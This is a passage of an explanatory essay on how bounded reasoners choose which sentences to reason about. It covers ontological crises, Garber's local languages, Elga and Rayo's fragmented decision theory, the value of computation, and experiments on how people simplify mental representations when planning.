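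3. Value each new state at the average value of the old states it translates into.

De Blanc tests this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five positions. A program starts from random translations and improves them in small steps. In the best of ten runs, it matches each new end with the corresponding old end and translates the new middle position into each of the two old inner positions with probability about one-half. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other position has a value of 0, as one would hope.

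The ends are easy because the agent can see them. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would give that position a value of 1 and the middle position a value of about 0.5. It is hard to see why the middle should be half as good, since the figure comes from the structure of the two models, which contains no information about why the agent wanted to be there. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, limited to certain models, and computationally intractable for large ones. The intractability is serious for a bounded reasoner, which would have to spend computation translating its values in order to adopt a better theory.

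A remedy that takes less computation is to keep the old value sentence in S and add a few sentences that link it to the new theory. Suppose the farmer adopts a model of the water pressure inside individual plants, and the model has no term for the crop as a whole. The farmer can add "at least nine-tenths of the plants live" and give "the crop survives" a high probability conditional on that sentence. Choosing nine-tenths over seven-tenths is partly a decision about what the farmer wants, so the farmer cannot settle it by observation alone.

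Sometimes the old concept carries over without such decisions. *Natural Latents* gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent concepts are a function of another agent's, even if the conditions are met with small errors. Roughly, the concept must account for all the correlation between separate parts of the data and be recoverable from any one part. Temperature is a good example, since a thermometer in either half of a still room gives nearly the same reading. "The crop survives" would qualify if drought killed either every plant or none, because any row would then show what had happened to the rest. If plants die one at a time, a single row is not enough, and the farmer must still choose a threshold.

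Translation can also fail when a value depends on a hypothesis that the reasoner has abandoned, because the new theory may contain nothing for the value to refer to. The Alignment Forum's entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of someone who loses faith in God. Goals that came from that faith may stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences. Linking sentences would not help someone whose aim was to please God, because no state in the new worldview counts as success.

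### Why hypotheses are the hardest kind to choose

A reasoner's senses and instruments supply a list of possible observations, and its preferences supply at least a first list of values, but nothing supplies a list of hypotheses. In the farmer's example, people had the observation and value sentences for more than 250 years before they had the hypothesis that connects them. Evangelista Torricelli built a mercury barometer in the 1640s, when farmers already cared about their crops, but meteorologists in Bergen introduced the idea of a weather front only around 1919.

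A bounded reasoner cannot search through every possible hypothesis. Ten yes-or-no signs can occur in 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1024, or about 10^308, hypotheses that only label each combination possible or impossible. The total number of hypotheses is even larger, because many different accounts of the world would give the same labels.

*Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation* describes a dispute over how to manage one's "stable of hypotheses". Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, seem to regard the problem as insoluble and so distrust induction. Bayesians seem to regard it as trivial, because they can assume an infinitely large stable. Solomonoff induction does this by including every program. On this account, it finds the right program almost entirely by eliminating those that don't match the observations. A bounded reasoner can eliminate hypotheses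 too, but it can't find the right one that way if S never included it.

Observations do offer a hint about where a hypothesis is missing. Suppose the farmer also watches for clouds building in the west, and this sign has the same probabilities as the barometer: 0.9 with a front and 0.1 without. Each sign then appears on 30% of evenings. If they were unrelated, both would appear on 9% of evenings. In fact both appear on

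0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.21,

or 21%. A farmer who has never heard of storm fronts can notice the excess and suspect a common cause, a style of inference that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended in the 1950s. This is a cheap test, since it needs only the pair table that the reasoner may already keep for updating.

The farmer can't identify the cause from the excess alone. A cause present on 30% of evenings, with each sign having a probability of 0.83 when it is present and 0.07 when it is absent, would produce almost the same figures. The farmer could add a placeholder, "whatever makes these signs appear together is present", and learn from experience how the crop fares when it is probably true. For this crop and these two signs, the placeholder might work as well as the real hypothesis. But it gives the farmer no reason to expect a shift in the wind or a drop in temperature. Someone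 who understood fronts could predict both before recording either.

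## One large set or several small ones

The sentences that help a farmer decide whether to irrigate are mostly useless for planning a trip to market. A reasoner could keep all its sentences in one large set, or keep a small set for each problem, each with its own observations, values and hypotheses, and use one set at a time.

Splitting the set saves computation. A truth table for fifty sentences has about 10^15 rows, whereas five sets of ten need five tables of 1,024 rows each, or 5,120 rows in all. However, the split loses every connection between sentences in different sets, because no table records them.

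| How the reasoner divides fifty sentences | Rows in all | Pairs within a set | Pairs that cross a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 50 | about 10^15 | 1,225 | 0 |
| Two sets of 25 | 67,108,864 | 600 | 625 |
| Five sets of 10 | 5,120 | 225 | 1,000 |
| Ten sets of 5 | 320 | 100 | 1,125 |

Most of the lost pairs may not matter, since the state of the road has little to do with the health of the crop. But losing a few important links can cause large errors. Suppose the sentences A1 to A50 form a chain in which each obviously implies the next, and the reasoner splits them in order into five sets of ten. It loses only four of the 49 links. If it is certain of A1, the first set makes it certain of A10. But A11 is true in only one of the second set's eleven possible rows, so maximum entropy gives it a probability of 1/11, even though A10 obviously implies A11.

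### Garber's local languages

Daniel Garber's 1983 paper *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* uses small languages to address a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But under Bayes' theorem the evidence seems to give the theory no support, because if a reasoner is already certain of the evidence E, then P(H given E) = P(H) for every hypothesis H.

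What Einstein learned in 1915 was that his theory implied the shift. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it considered the theory, so it could not have learned it. Garber's remedy, as Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, describe it, has two parts:

- The reasoner assigns probabilities only over a local language. This contains the sentences that concern it in the problem at hand, and everything it can build from them with "and", "or" and "not".
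- The language also includes sentences of the form "A implies B". The reasoner treats each of these as a basic sentence with no internal structure, so it can be uncertain of them.

Suppose a physicist gives H a probability of 0.2 and has not worked out whether H implies E. A true theory of gravity ought to account for Mercury's orbit, so the physicist gives "H implies E" a probability of 0.6 if H is true. A false theory would be unlikely to produce exactly the right figure, so the probability is 0.1 if H is false. When the physicist finishes the calculation and finds that H does imply E, the probability of H becomes

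(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

The rise depends on the physicist's starting numbers. Logic would also have allowed 0.6 in both cases, and then the discovery would have changed nothing. Garber's account allows a reasoner to learn from logic but doesn't determine how much the reasoner should learn. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, extended the approach in 2015 to hypotheses that explain the old evidence without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

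Skipper and Bjerring repeat Ellery Eells's 1985 objection that even a small language contains extremely complicated logical truths, and Garber's reasoner has to be certain of all of them. The force of this objection depends on the size of the language. With ten basic sentences, a computer can test any compound of reasonable length by going through 1,024 truth-table rows, so omniscience within the language is feasible, but it isn't with fifty. A person would struggle even with ten, so the objection is much stronger against Garber's account as a description of people.

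Skipper and Bjerring add that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, and that a model that restricts their language leaves this out. This objection is again weaker against small sets as a design, because a reasoner with limited resources can restrict its language to save them.

Sentences about implication add more computation. Ten sentences have 90 possible implications from one to another. If the reasoner treated all of them as further basic sentences, its truth table would grow from 2^10 rows to as many as 2^100, or about 10^30. A reasoner that follows Garber can therefore represent only a few implications at a time. It also needs a rule that removes the rows in which A and "A implies B" are true and B is false, since otherwise "implies" would have no meaning.

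### Hacking and Gaifman on limited deduction

Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal relaxes the logic without changing the language. A proposition is "personally possible" for someone who does not know that it is false. A personally entails B if "A and not B" is not personally possible. The person's probabilities must satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) only in that case.

Hacking did not require personal knowledge to include even its simplest consequences. He called it a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions", because he thought such conditions lead almost to divine knowledge. His proposal therefore avoids omniscience, but it also allows someone to miss any implication, however obvious.

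He tried to restore some constraints by appealing to the sure losses that incoherent probabilities allow. He pointed out that nobody can blame a person for losing this way to a logically omniscient bookmaker, but a person who loses to a bookmaker with the same knowledge has made a mistake. Eells replied that such a bookmaker would miss the same incoherences as the person, so anyone unaware of an incoherence would count as rational.

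Eells is right about the argument as stated. The argument is stronger if the bookmaker has the same abilities as the reasoner and a little more time. If the bookmaker may search for proofs of up to ten steps, for example, the reasoner has to respect every implication with a proof that short, which amounts to checking to a fixed depth.

In his 2004 work on limited deductive resources, Gaifman also stressed that a person's probabilities for mathematical statements shift with context. Someone who considers only the size of a particular hundred-digit number n should give "n is prime" a probability of about 1 in 230. If they notice that the last digit is 7, they can rule out 2 and 5 as factors, and the probability rises to about 1 in 92. If they add up the digits and find that 3 is not a factor either, it rises to about 1 in 61. Although all the digits were available from the start, the probability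 depends on which facts about n the person has represented. Two small sets can therefore give the same sentence different probabilities without either set containing an error.

### Elga and Rayo's fragmented decision theory

Elga and Rayo represent one mind by several probability functions to avoid the problem of long chains of obvious steps. They do not use a single incoherent function because its results could depend on how an option or a piece of evidence is described. Suppose someone has to press a piano key with a finger of the left hand, and one option is the ring finger, which is the second finger from the left and the fourth from the right. An incoherent reasoner can give these two descriptions different expected values, so the theory would have to specify which description to use, and it is hard to see on what grounds. Similarly, updating on "sunny and windy" could give a different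 result from updating on "windy and sunny".

Their alternative is an "access table". Each row pairs a choice condition, which is a type of situation the person might be choosing in, with the probability function that guides them in that situation. A condition includes which sentences are salient, meaning at the front of the person's mind.

Elga and Rayo give the example of a crossword clue for a six-letter word ending in MT. One solver leaves the answer blank, despite being able to spell "dreamt", using it in essays, and being ready to say yes if someone asked whether it is an English word ending in MT. The solver's table has one row for working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind, which gives a high probability to its being a word with that spelling, and another for working on it without "dreamt" in mind, which gives a low probability. In each condition, the solver should choose the option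 with the highest expected utility according to that condition's row.

Elga and Rayo cite a practical reason for minds to work like this. Christopher Cherniak argued that a creature with a large memory needs a small short-term store, which it can search and check for consistency quickly. Fleisher's *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* (2021) applies fragmentation to the problem Garber was trying to solve.

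The probabilities in each row are coherent over possible worlds, but these include worlds in which "and", "or" and "not" do not have their usual meanings. A row can therefore give some probability to "it is sunny and windy" being true while "it is sunny" is false. Local coherence limits this. In every condition, the three words must behave normally when applied to the salient sentences. If A and B are salient, then

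- P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and likewise for B;
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B);
- P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) or P(B).

This implies nothing about sentences that are not salient. The steps of a long chain of inferences can therefore hold in different rows, with no row containing the whole chain. Elga and Rayo call logical competence a global feature of the table. Their example is the logician Gottlob Frege just before June 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that his system was inconsistent. Frege understood every obvious inference in his system, and each had a place somewhere in his table. He missed the contradiction because the instance of his axiom that produces it was not salient to him until he read Russell's letter.

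Even local coherence can be too strict a requirement. In a card-drawing example that Elga and Rayo credit to Sinan Dogramaci, someone assigns probability 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. Local coherence then requires them to assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart", but many sensible people would get this slightly wrong. Elga and Rayo accept the point and describe local coherence as part of a toy model that defines "obvious" more simply than any real person's abilities would justify.

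### Watson's bet

The theory explains why Watson may look at the note with the answer to Moriarty's puzzle. In his present condition, no row he can use makes him certain of the answer, so the note has value for him. Elga and Rayo then give Watson a harder test. For £5, he can buy a ticket that pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

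The first half is true exactly when S is true, and the second half is true exactly when W is true and S is false, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. The ticket is therefore worthless, but Watson can't see this at a glance.

He works it out by attending to the parts of the sentence. Whenever he enters a new condition, he learns some logical information about the salient sentences from local coherence and updates every row of his table on it. For example, once S and "not W" are salient, "S and not W" is true in every row exactly when both are true. After he has attended to enough parts, the whole sentence has a probability of 0 in every row, and he declines the bet.

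An appendix to the paper contains a simple model in which each sentence, simple or compound, starts as an independent toss of a fair coin. The table applies this model to a Watson who works from the outside in.

| Sentences Watson attends to | What he learns | P(ticket pays) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Nothing yet | 1/2 | £45.00 |
| Its two halves | Both must be true | 1/4 | £20.00 |
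| The two parts of the second half | Both must be true | 1/8 | £7.50 |
| "S and not W", S | Either makes the first half true | 3/16 | £13.75 |
| S, "not W" | The first half amounts to S | 1/8 | £7.50 |
| "S and W", W | Either makes "(S and W) or W" true | 3/16 | £13.75 |
| S, W | "(S and W) or W" amounts to W | 1/8 | £7.50 |
| "W and S" | Its negation is false if S and W are true | 0 | −£5.00 |

If Watson stopped at any point before the last step, he would buy the ticket. Two of the valid steps raise the ticket's expected value. Elga and Rayo's own Watson starts with the smallest parts. If he connects the whole sentence to its two halves last, the sentence's probability stays at 1/2 until that step and then drops to 0.

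Watson succeeds because every row keeps all the information he has gathered. If each row had kept only its own link, none would have contained the contradiction. Elga and Rayo assume perfect memory for simplicity, and suggest that some rows would not update in a fuller model. But with perfect memory, the rows share more and more logical information as Watson thinks, so for this purpose they behave like one growing set.

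The theory also does not provide the savings calculated above. Each row is a probability function over a vast space of possible worlds, and Elga and Rayo intend the table as an outsider's description of Watson, without claiming that he stores or calculates it. To save memory, a bounded reasoner would have to pair each condition with a small set of sentences and limit the number of conditions. Elga and Rayo want conditions fine enough to capture a person's rational behaviour but coarse enough to describe it systematically, since a separate row for every situation would be little more than a list of what the person does.

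### Does omniscience return inside each fragment?

Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that the problem of logical omniscience remains within a single fragment. Suppose a logic student knows some premises and a general rule in the same fragment. The rule might be that whenever two sentences are true, so is the sentence that joins them with "and". Knowing something in a fragment means that it is true in every world that is possible according to the fragment. If the premises and the rule are true in all those worlds, then so is every sentence that follows from them. The student therefore already knows all of these consequences, including those that take thousands of applications of the rule to derive.

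Local coherence alone does not lead to this result. In the coin-toss model, a student who attends only to A and B and is certain of both is also certain of "A and B". But "B and (A and B)" still has a probability of 1/2, because "A and B" is not yet salient as a part of something longer. Bjerring and Tang anticipate this defence and ask why a slightly longer sentence should fail to be salient when the student has all its parts and the rule in mind.

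Their stronger objection is that the model avoids omniscience only if no row ever contains the rule in its general form, yet students learn such rules in their first year. One could respond that no fragment ever contains enough premises and rules to derive much. Bjerring and Tang reply that a mind divided this finely could fail to take even the most obvious steps, so the theory would no longer explain logical competence.

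Elga and Rayo's treatment of belief suggests a better answer. They hold that a person believes something if the table as a whole predicts the right behaviour, even if no single row gives it a high probability. On this view, a student knows the rule if she generally applies it to whichever sentences she is attending to. Bjerring and Tang consider a similar suggestion from a referee and respond that it needs an account of how fragments combine, and that it doesn't rule out the student also knowing the rule as a general statement.

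The response is reasonable about students, but a designed reasoner can avoid the problem by storing the rule in its program as an instruction to apply to the sentences in the current set, without giving the rule a probability. It would then apply the rule only as often as its time allows.

### When the sets disagree

The farmer's irrigation set and travel set might both contain "a storm front is arriving", with a probability of 0.25. When the farmer sees the barometer falling, the probability in the irrigation set rises to 0.75. The travel set has no sentence about barometers, so its probability stays at 0.25. While thinking about the field, the farmer would pay up to 0.75 for a ticket worth 1 if a front arrives. While thinking about the road, the farmer would sell the same ticket for 0.25. A farmer who made both trades at those prices would lose 0.50 whether or not a front arrived.

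Nothing in Elga and Rayo's choice rule prevents this. They quote Robert Stalnaker's view that each of a person's actions can be rational, guided by a coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all. That is a plausible standard for judging one action, but actions that each meet it can still work against each other. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their minds more unified, but their inference rule passes on only logical information, so it does not cover the barometer.

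A bounded reasoner can fix this by passing the new probability of the shared sentence from one set to the other. The probability of a front has risen from 0.25 to 0.75, so in the travel set the farmer multiplies the probability of every row in which a front is arriving by 3, and that of every other row by 1/3. Suppose the road floods with probability 0.6 if a front arrives and 0.1 if not. The probability of a flood then rises from 0.225 to 0.475, although the travel set still contains nothing about barometers. This gives the right answer if the barometer is relevant to the road only as a sign of a front.

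The same method repairs the chain of fifty sentences. The reasoner adds A10 to the second set, A20 to the third, and so on, so that neighbouring sets share one sentence. Four of the sets now have eleven sentences and one has ten, for a total of 9,216 rows. Certainty about A1 reaches A10 in the first set, passes to the second set through that shared sentence, and eventually reaches A50. If neighbouring sets had to share five sentences, each of the five sets would have fourteen, and the total would be 81,920 rows, still a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^15 rows in a single table. Because the sets form a line with no loops, tables that agree on their overlaps always match some joint distribution over all fifty sentences, as pair tables on a tree do.

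The repair works only if the reasoner shares the right sentences. Bjerring and Tang mention the philosopher David Lewis's confession that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Suppose he had kept the street's direction and "the two are parallel" in a set for walking, and the railway's direction and "the two are parallel" in a set for catching trains. The sets would have agreed on the sentence they shared, but he would have needed both directions in the same set to find the mistake.

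## When one more sentence is worth its cost

A reasoner could avoid mistakes like Lewis's by putting every pair of sentences together, but it would then have one large set again, where each added sentence can double the computation. It needs a way to decide which sentences are worth adding.

A natural rule is to include a sentence if the expected improvement in the reasoner's decisions is worth more than the computing time the sentence requires. To compare the two, the reasoner has to put them in the same units, for example by valuing computing time at what it could gain by using that time for something else.

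### The value of a computation

The rule comes from the theory of information value, which Ronald Howard developed in 1966 to work out what a piece of evidence is worth to a decision-maker. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces how others applied the theory to thinking. In 1968 James Matheson used it to value computations, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control a chess program's search. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that decide optimally what to compute before they act. He also called a probability "dynamic" if thinking can change it without new evidence. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed these ideas into a theory of rational metareasoning, meaning reasoning about what to reason about, and tested it on the board game Othello.

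Suppose a reasoner could act now, choosing whatever looks best on its present probabilities. Or it could carry out a computation c first and then choose whatever looks best. If it acts straight after c, the value of the computation is

(average value of the best action after c) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of c).

The average weights each possible result of c by the probability the reasoner assigns to it. For a sentence, c means adding it to S, finding out whether it is true, and adjusting the other probabilities to match. The marginal rule is to add the sentence if this value is positive.

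A logically omniscient reasoner would never have a use for the rule, because it already knows the result of every computation.

### A bet and two lemmas

Suppose a reasoner can accept or decline a bet that pays 10 if Q is true and loses 10 if Q is false. Declining is worth 0. If the reasoner assigns Q probability p, accepting has an expected value of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which is also 0 when p = 0.5.

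Checking a certain lemma would move P(Q) to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. At 0.8 the reasoner would accept the bet and expect to win 6. At 0.2 it would decline and get 0. The average is 3, so the lemma is worth 3 before its cost. Checking a second lemma as well would move P(Q) to 0.9 or 0.1 instead. The reasoner would then win 8 on average half the time and 0 the other half, which is worth 4. If each lemma costs 2, the results are:

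| Lemmas checked | P(Q) afterwards | Expected winnings | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.8 or 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9 or 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The reasoner should include the first lemma and omit the second, which adds 1 to expected winnings but has a computational cost of 2. The second lemma adds 1 whether the first raises or lowers P(Q). If P(Q) has risen to 0.8, the second lemma will raise it to 0.9 with probability 7/8 and lower it to 0.1 with probability 1/8, so expected winnings increase from 6 to 7. If P(Q) has fallen to 0.2, the second lemma increases expected winnings from 0 to 1.

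A full proof or refutation of Q would be worth 5, because the reasoner would win 10 half the time and decline the bet otherwise. No collection of lemmas can be worth more than that for this bet. A lemma that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. For example, if P(Q) were already 0.8 and a lemma could only move it to 0.9 or 0.7, the reasoner would accept the bet in every case, so its expected winnings would be 6 with or without the lemma.

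### Better decisions and better accuracy

The second lemma looks more useful if the aim is accuracy rather than winning this bet. The logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, gives a forecaster a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. With logarithms to base 2, the reasoner's average penalty on Q is 1 at the start, 0.72 after the first lemma and 0.47 after both. The second lemma therefore reduces the penalty by 0.25, almost as much as the first lemma's 0.28, though it is worth only a third as much for the bet.

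Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that under the logarithmic score, the one-step value of a computation before cost equals the amount of information it is expected to provide. For other goals, the most informative computation can be a very poor choice. Suppose the reasoner also has a bet of 0.01 on an unrelated sentence R, with P(R) = 0.5. A lemma that settles R provides more than three times as much information as the first lemma about Q, but it is worth only 0.005. Tuisov also proves that when losses are bounded, a computation that provides very little information about what determines them cannot be worth much.

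Accuracy is still a sensible goal for a reasoner that doesn't know which decisions it will face. MacFie notes that for any proper scoring rule (one that rewards forecasters for stating their actual probabilities), there is a set of decisions in which doing well amounts to getting a good score. The logarithmic score suits a reasoner that expects bets on Q at many odds, where moving its probability for Q from 0.8 to 0.9 will sometimes change the decision.

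Before subtracting computational cost, the one-step value of a computation cannot be negative if the reasoner's present probability equals the average of its possible later ones. Tuisov proves this by noting that the reasoner can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. But a reasoner that checks only some connections can violate the assumption about averages. In the earlier example, adding ten unrelated sentences and ten implications raised P(X) from 0.5 to 0.95 with no evidence for X. Suppose a bet pays 10 if X is true and loses 12 if it is false. At 0.5 the reasoner would decline. At 0.95 it would accept, expecting to win almost 9, but if sentences like X are true half the time, it would lose 1 on average. In that case, the twenty sentences would make its decisions worse even with no computational cost.

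### Sentences that are worthless alone

The marginal rule can also fail when the probabilities are right. Suppose Q is true if and only if exactly one of the sentences A and B is true. A and B are independent, and each has probability 0.5. If the reasoner checks only A, P(Q) stays at 0.5 whether A is true or false, because Q still depends on B. The same holds if it checks only B. Each sentence alone is worth 0 and costs 2, so a reasoner that judges them one at a time will omit both, even though together they cost 4 and settle Q, which is worth 5.

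Judging sentences in pairs would fix this case but not the general problem. Suppose Q is true when an odd number of ten such sentences are true. Checking any nine of them leaves P(Q) at 0.5, and checking the tenth then determines whether Q is true. If each sentence costs 0.4, checking all ten is worth 5 and costs 4, while checking fewer adds cost with no benefit. With fifty candidate sentences, a reasoner would have to consider about 10^15 groups to be sure of finding the best one.

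Judging sentences separately can also lead a reasoner to include too many. If two lemmas are equivalent and each would move P(Q) to 0.8 or 0.2, each is worth 3 alone, but the second is worth nothing once the reasoner has checked the first. The reasoner can avoid this mistake more easily, by valuing each new sentence given the ones it has already added.

The theory handles the case of A and B by counting what a computation makes possible later. Russell and Wefald defined the value of a computation assuming the reasoner continues optimally afterwards. Once it has checked A, checking B would gain 5 for a cost of 2. The full value of starting with A is therefore 5 − 4 = 1, so the reasoner should start. The one-step formula omits this later gain because it assumes the reasoner will act immediately after the next computation.

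### What has been proved

The best policy is to stop exactly when no available computation has positive full value, costs included. Tuisov shows that for a finite problem, one can find this policy by working backwards from the last possible computation, but adds that doing so is generally as hard as solving the original problem. The one-step value is much easier to calculate, and Hay and colleagues prove two results about when a reasoner can rely on it:

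- If the one-step rule recommends a computation, the best policy also continues computing.
- If the one-step rule recommends stopping now and in every situation the reasoner could reach by computing further, the best policy stops too.

In the first bet, the reasoner can safely stop after one lemma, because the only computation left is worth less than it costs. With A and B, a reasoner following the one-step rule would stop at the start, but would check B if it had already checked A. The second result therefore doesn't apply, and stopping is a mistake. Hay and colleagues say that reasoners following the one-step rule tend to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation.

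They also prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For the bet on Q, this limit is 5/2, so a reasoner that pays 2 per lemma should check at most 2.5 lemmas on average. The limit applies only to the average, and the best policy can sometimes spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. In one of their examples, the reasoner runs simulations to compare an action with a known chance of success against one that is either somewhat better or somewhat worse. If successes and failures keep cancelling out, the best policy is to keep simulating for as long as they do, although a long run of this kind is very unlikely.

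Some problems have a firm limit on how many simulations are worth running. Suppose one action succeeds with a known probability and the other with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A success adds 1 to the payoff, and each simulation of the second action subtracts c. The best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if c is 0.01.

Another result shows that a reasoner cannot give each computation a fixed score and always choose the highest. Suppose it has three possible actions. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and the third has a known value. For 0.2 each, the reasoner can find out exactly what the first and second are worth. If it continues optimally after its first check, its net gain over acting immediately is:

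| Known value of the third action | Starting with the first action | Starting with the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Raising the value of the third action reverses the order of the two checks, even though neither check gives any information about that action. Similarly, whether a sentence is worth including in S can depend on options that the sentence doesn't mention.

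These results apply only roughly to choosing a set of sentences. Hay and colleagues assume that every computation takes the same effort, whereas adding a sentence usually takes more when S is already large. Tuisov allows the effort to change and new computations to appear as the reasoner proceeds, but describes the best policy without giving a fast way to find it. Both also assume that the reasoner has suitable probabilities for the results of computations it has not run, which are hard for a bounded reasoner to get right.

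### The regress objection

To apply the rule to the first lemma, the reasoner had to know that checking it would move P(Q) to 0.8 or 0.2, and finding that out also takes computation. Deciding whether this extra computation is worthwhile would take still more computation, and so on without end.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, describe a related paradox about simplified models of a scene. Measuring exactly how much accuracy a simplification loses requires running the full model for comparison, and by then the simplification is no longer needed. Searching for the best simplification therefore takes more work than including everything.

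The objection is decisive against a reasoner that must compute exact values at every level, but it has less force against one that estimates values with little computation and stops there. Suppose a reasoner has a hundred separate bets like the one on Q, with one candidate lemma for each. Ten of the lemmas are as useful as the first lemma above, and the other ninety are irrelevant. Checking a lemma still costs 2. The table compares four ways of choosing which lemmas to check.

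| Method | Cost of choosing | Cost of checking | Winnings | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check all 100 | 0 | 200 | 30 | −170 |
| Value each lemma exactly, at 0.2 each | 20 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Use a rough rule, at 0.01 each, that selects ten lemmas, nine of them useful | 1 | 20 | 27 | 6 |

The exact method finds every useful lemma, but finding them takes more computation than they are worth. The rough rule misses one useful lemma and wastes 2 units on an irrelevant one, but it takes so little computation that the reasoner still gains overall. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) makes the same point about planning, where choosing computations optimally is intractable, but choosing them with some care can be better than either optimizing the choice or taking no care over it.

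The one-step value is one such rough rule. Another is the "blinkered" policy of Hay and colleagues, in which the reasoner considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. With this policy, the reasoner would find the value of checking both A and B, since both concern the bet on Q. Hay and colleagues report that their approximate rules did better in Go than rules borrowed from the theory of repeated gambling, which treat each simulated move as if its gains and losses were real.

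A reasoner can also learn which computations tend to be useful. *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents a method that estimates the full value of a computation from quantities that are easier to calculate, including the one-step value and the value of perfect information, and learns from practice how to combine them. The computation spent on learning is then spread over many problems. If a reasoner spends 50 units learning how useful a certain kind of lemma is, and uses the result in a thousand later problems, that comes to 0.05 units per problem. But this works only if later problems resemble earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues object that such strategies don't easily generalise to new tasks.

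Neither reply explains why the reasoner should stop at one level of estimation instead of two. Bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out in 1995, answers this by requiring the whole program to be optimal instead of each computation. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. It doesn't have to justify each computation or establish that it is optimal. In the table above, each method is a program, and the rough rule is the best of the four because it has the highest net winnings. A program that estimated the value of its own estimates would be better only if its net winnings were higher.

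MacFie similarly looks for the method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements that has the best average score among all methods within a fixed resource limit. The average has to cover a realistic range of problems. MacFie observes that if we judge methods by their worst case instead, always answering 1/2 is the best available method unless some method can solve the problem exactly.

Bounded optimality shows that "the best that this machine can do" is a coherent standard, which answers the regress objection in principle. But someone still has to find the program that meets that standard. MacFie assumes an analyst who can evaluate any method, and admits that no such analyst exists. Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded optimal programs for a limited class of tasks with deadlines, such as sorting mail. These tasks are much narrower than choosing sentences for a general reasoner.

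### Do people simplify by usefulness?

People face the same problem whenever they plan, and experiments can test what they leave out. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, published in *Nature* in 2022, showed people mazes on a screen and asked them to move a dot to a goal. Each maze had fixed walls in the centre and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. The model that Ho and colleagues tested gives each possible set of obstacles a score:

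value of a representation = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of obstacles in it.

The model first plans a route as if only the represented obstacles existed, then calculates how well that plan would work in the real maze. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so an obstacle is worth representing roughly when doing so saves more than one step. The model scores every possible set of obstacles (128 sets in a maze with seven obstacles), so it can identify obstacles that matter only in combination.

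In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included. In another experiment, 78 people were asked to recall where obstacles had been in mazes where some useful obstacles were far from the best route. The model predicted both how accurately they remembered and how confident they were.

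People might have remembered these obstacles only because they had looked at them or moved past them. To test this, Ho and colleagues showed 88 new participants the same patterns for the same length of time without asking them to plan. Another 80 followed a trail along routes that earlier participants had taken. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered. In another version, participants had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and the model predicted which ones they would look at.

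This is good evidence that usefulness affects what people represent, but weaker evidence for Ho and colleagues' conclusion that people balance usefulness and cost optimally. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalysed two of their datasets, added an experiment in which 35 people planned routes through 24 new mazes, and found systematic departures from their model. People's awareness of an obstacle rose with their awareness of its nearest neighbours, even after accounting for its usefulness. They tended to notice useless obstacles beside useful ones, and their reports were closer to the ideal when the useful obstacles were all on the left or all on the right. A version of the model that averages each obstacle's score with those of its neighbours fitted the reports better.

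Participants did not seem to do worse when they departed from the ideal. In the new experiment, they solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and were faster on the mazes where the original model explained their awareness less well. The mazes may have been too easy for a poor choice of obstacles to hurt performance.

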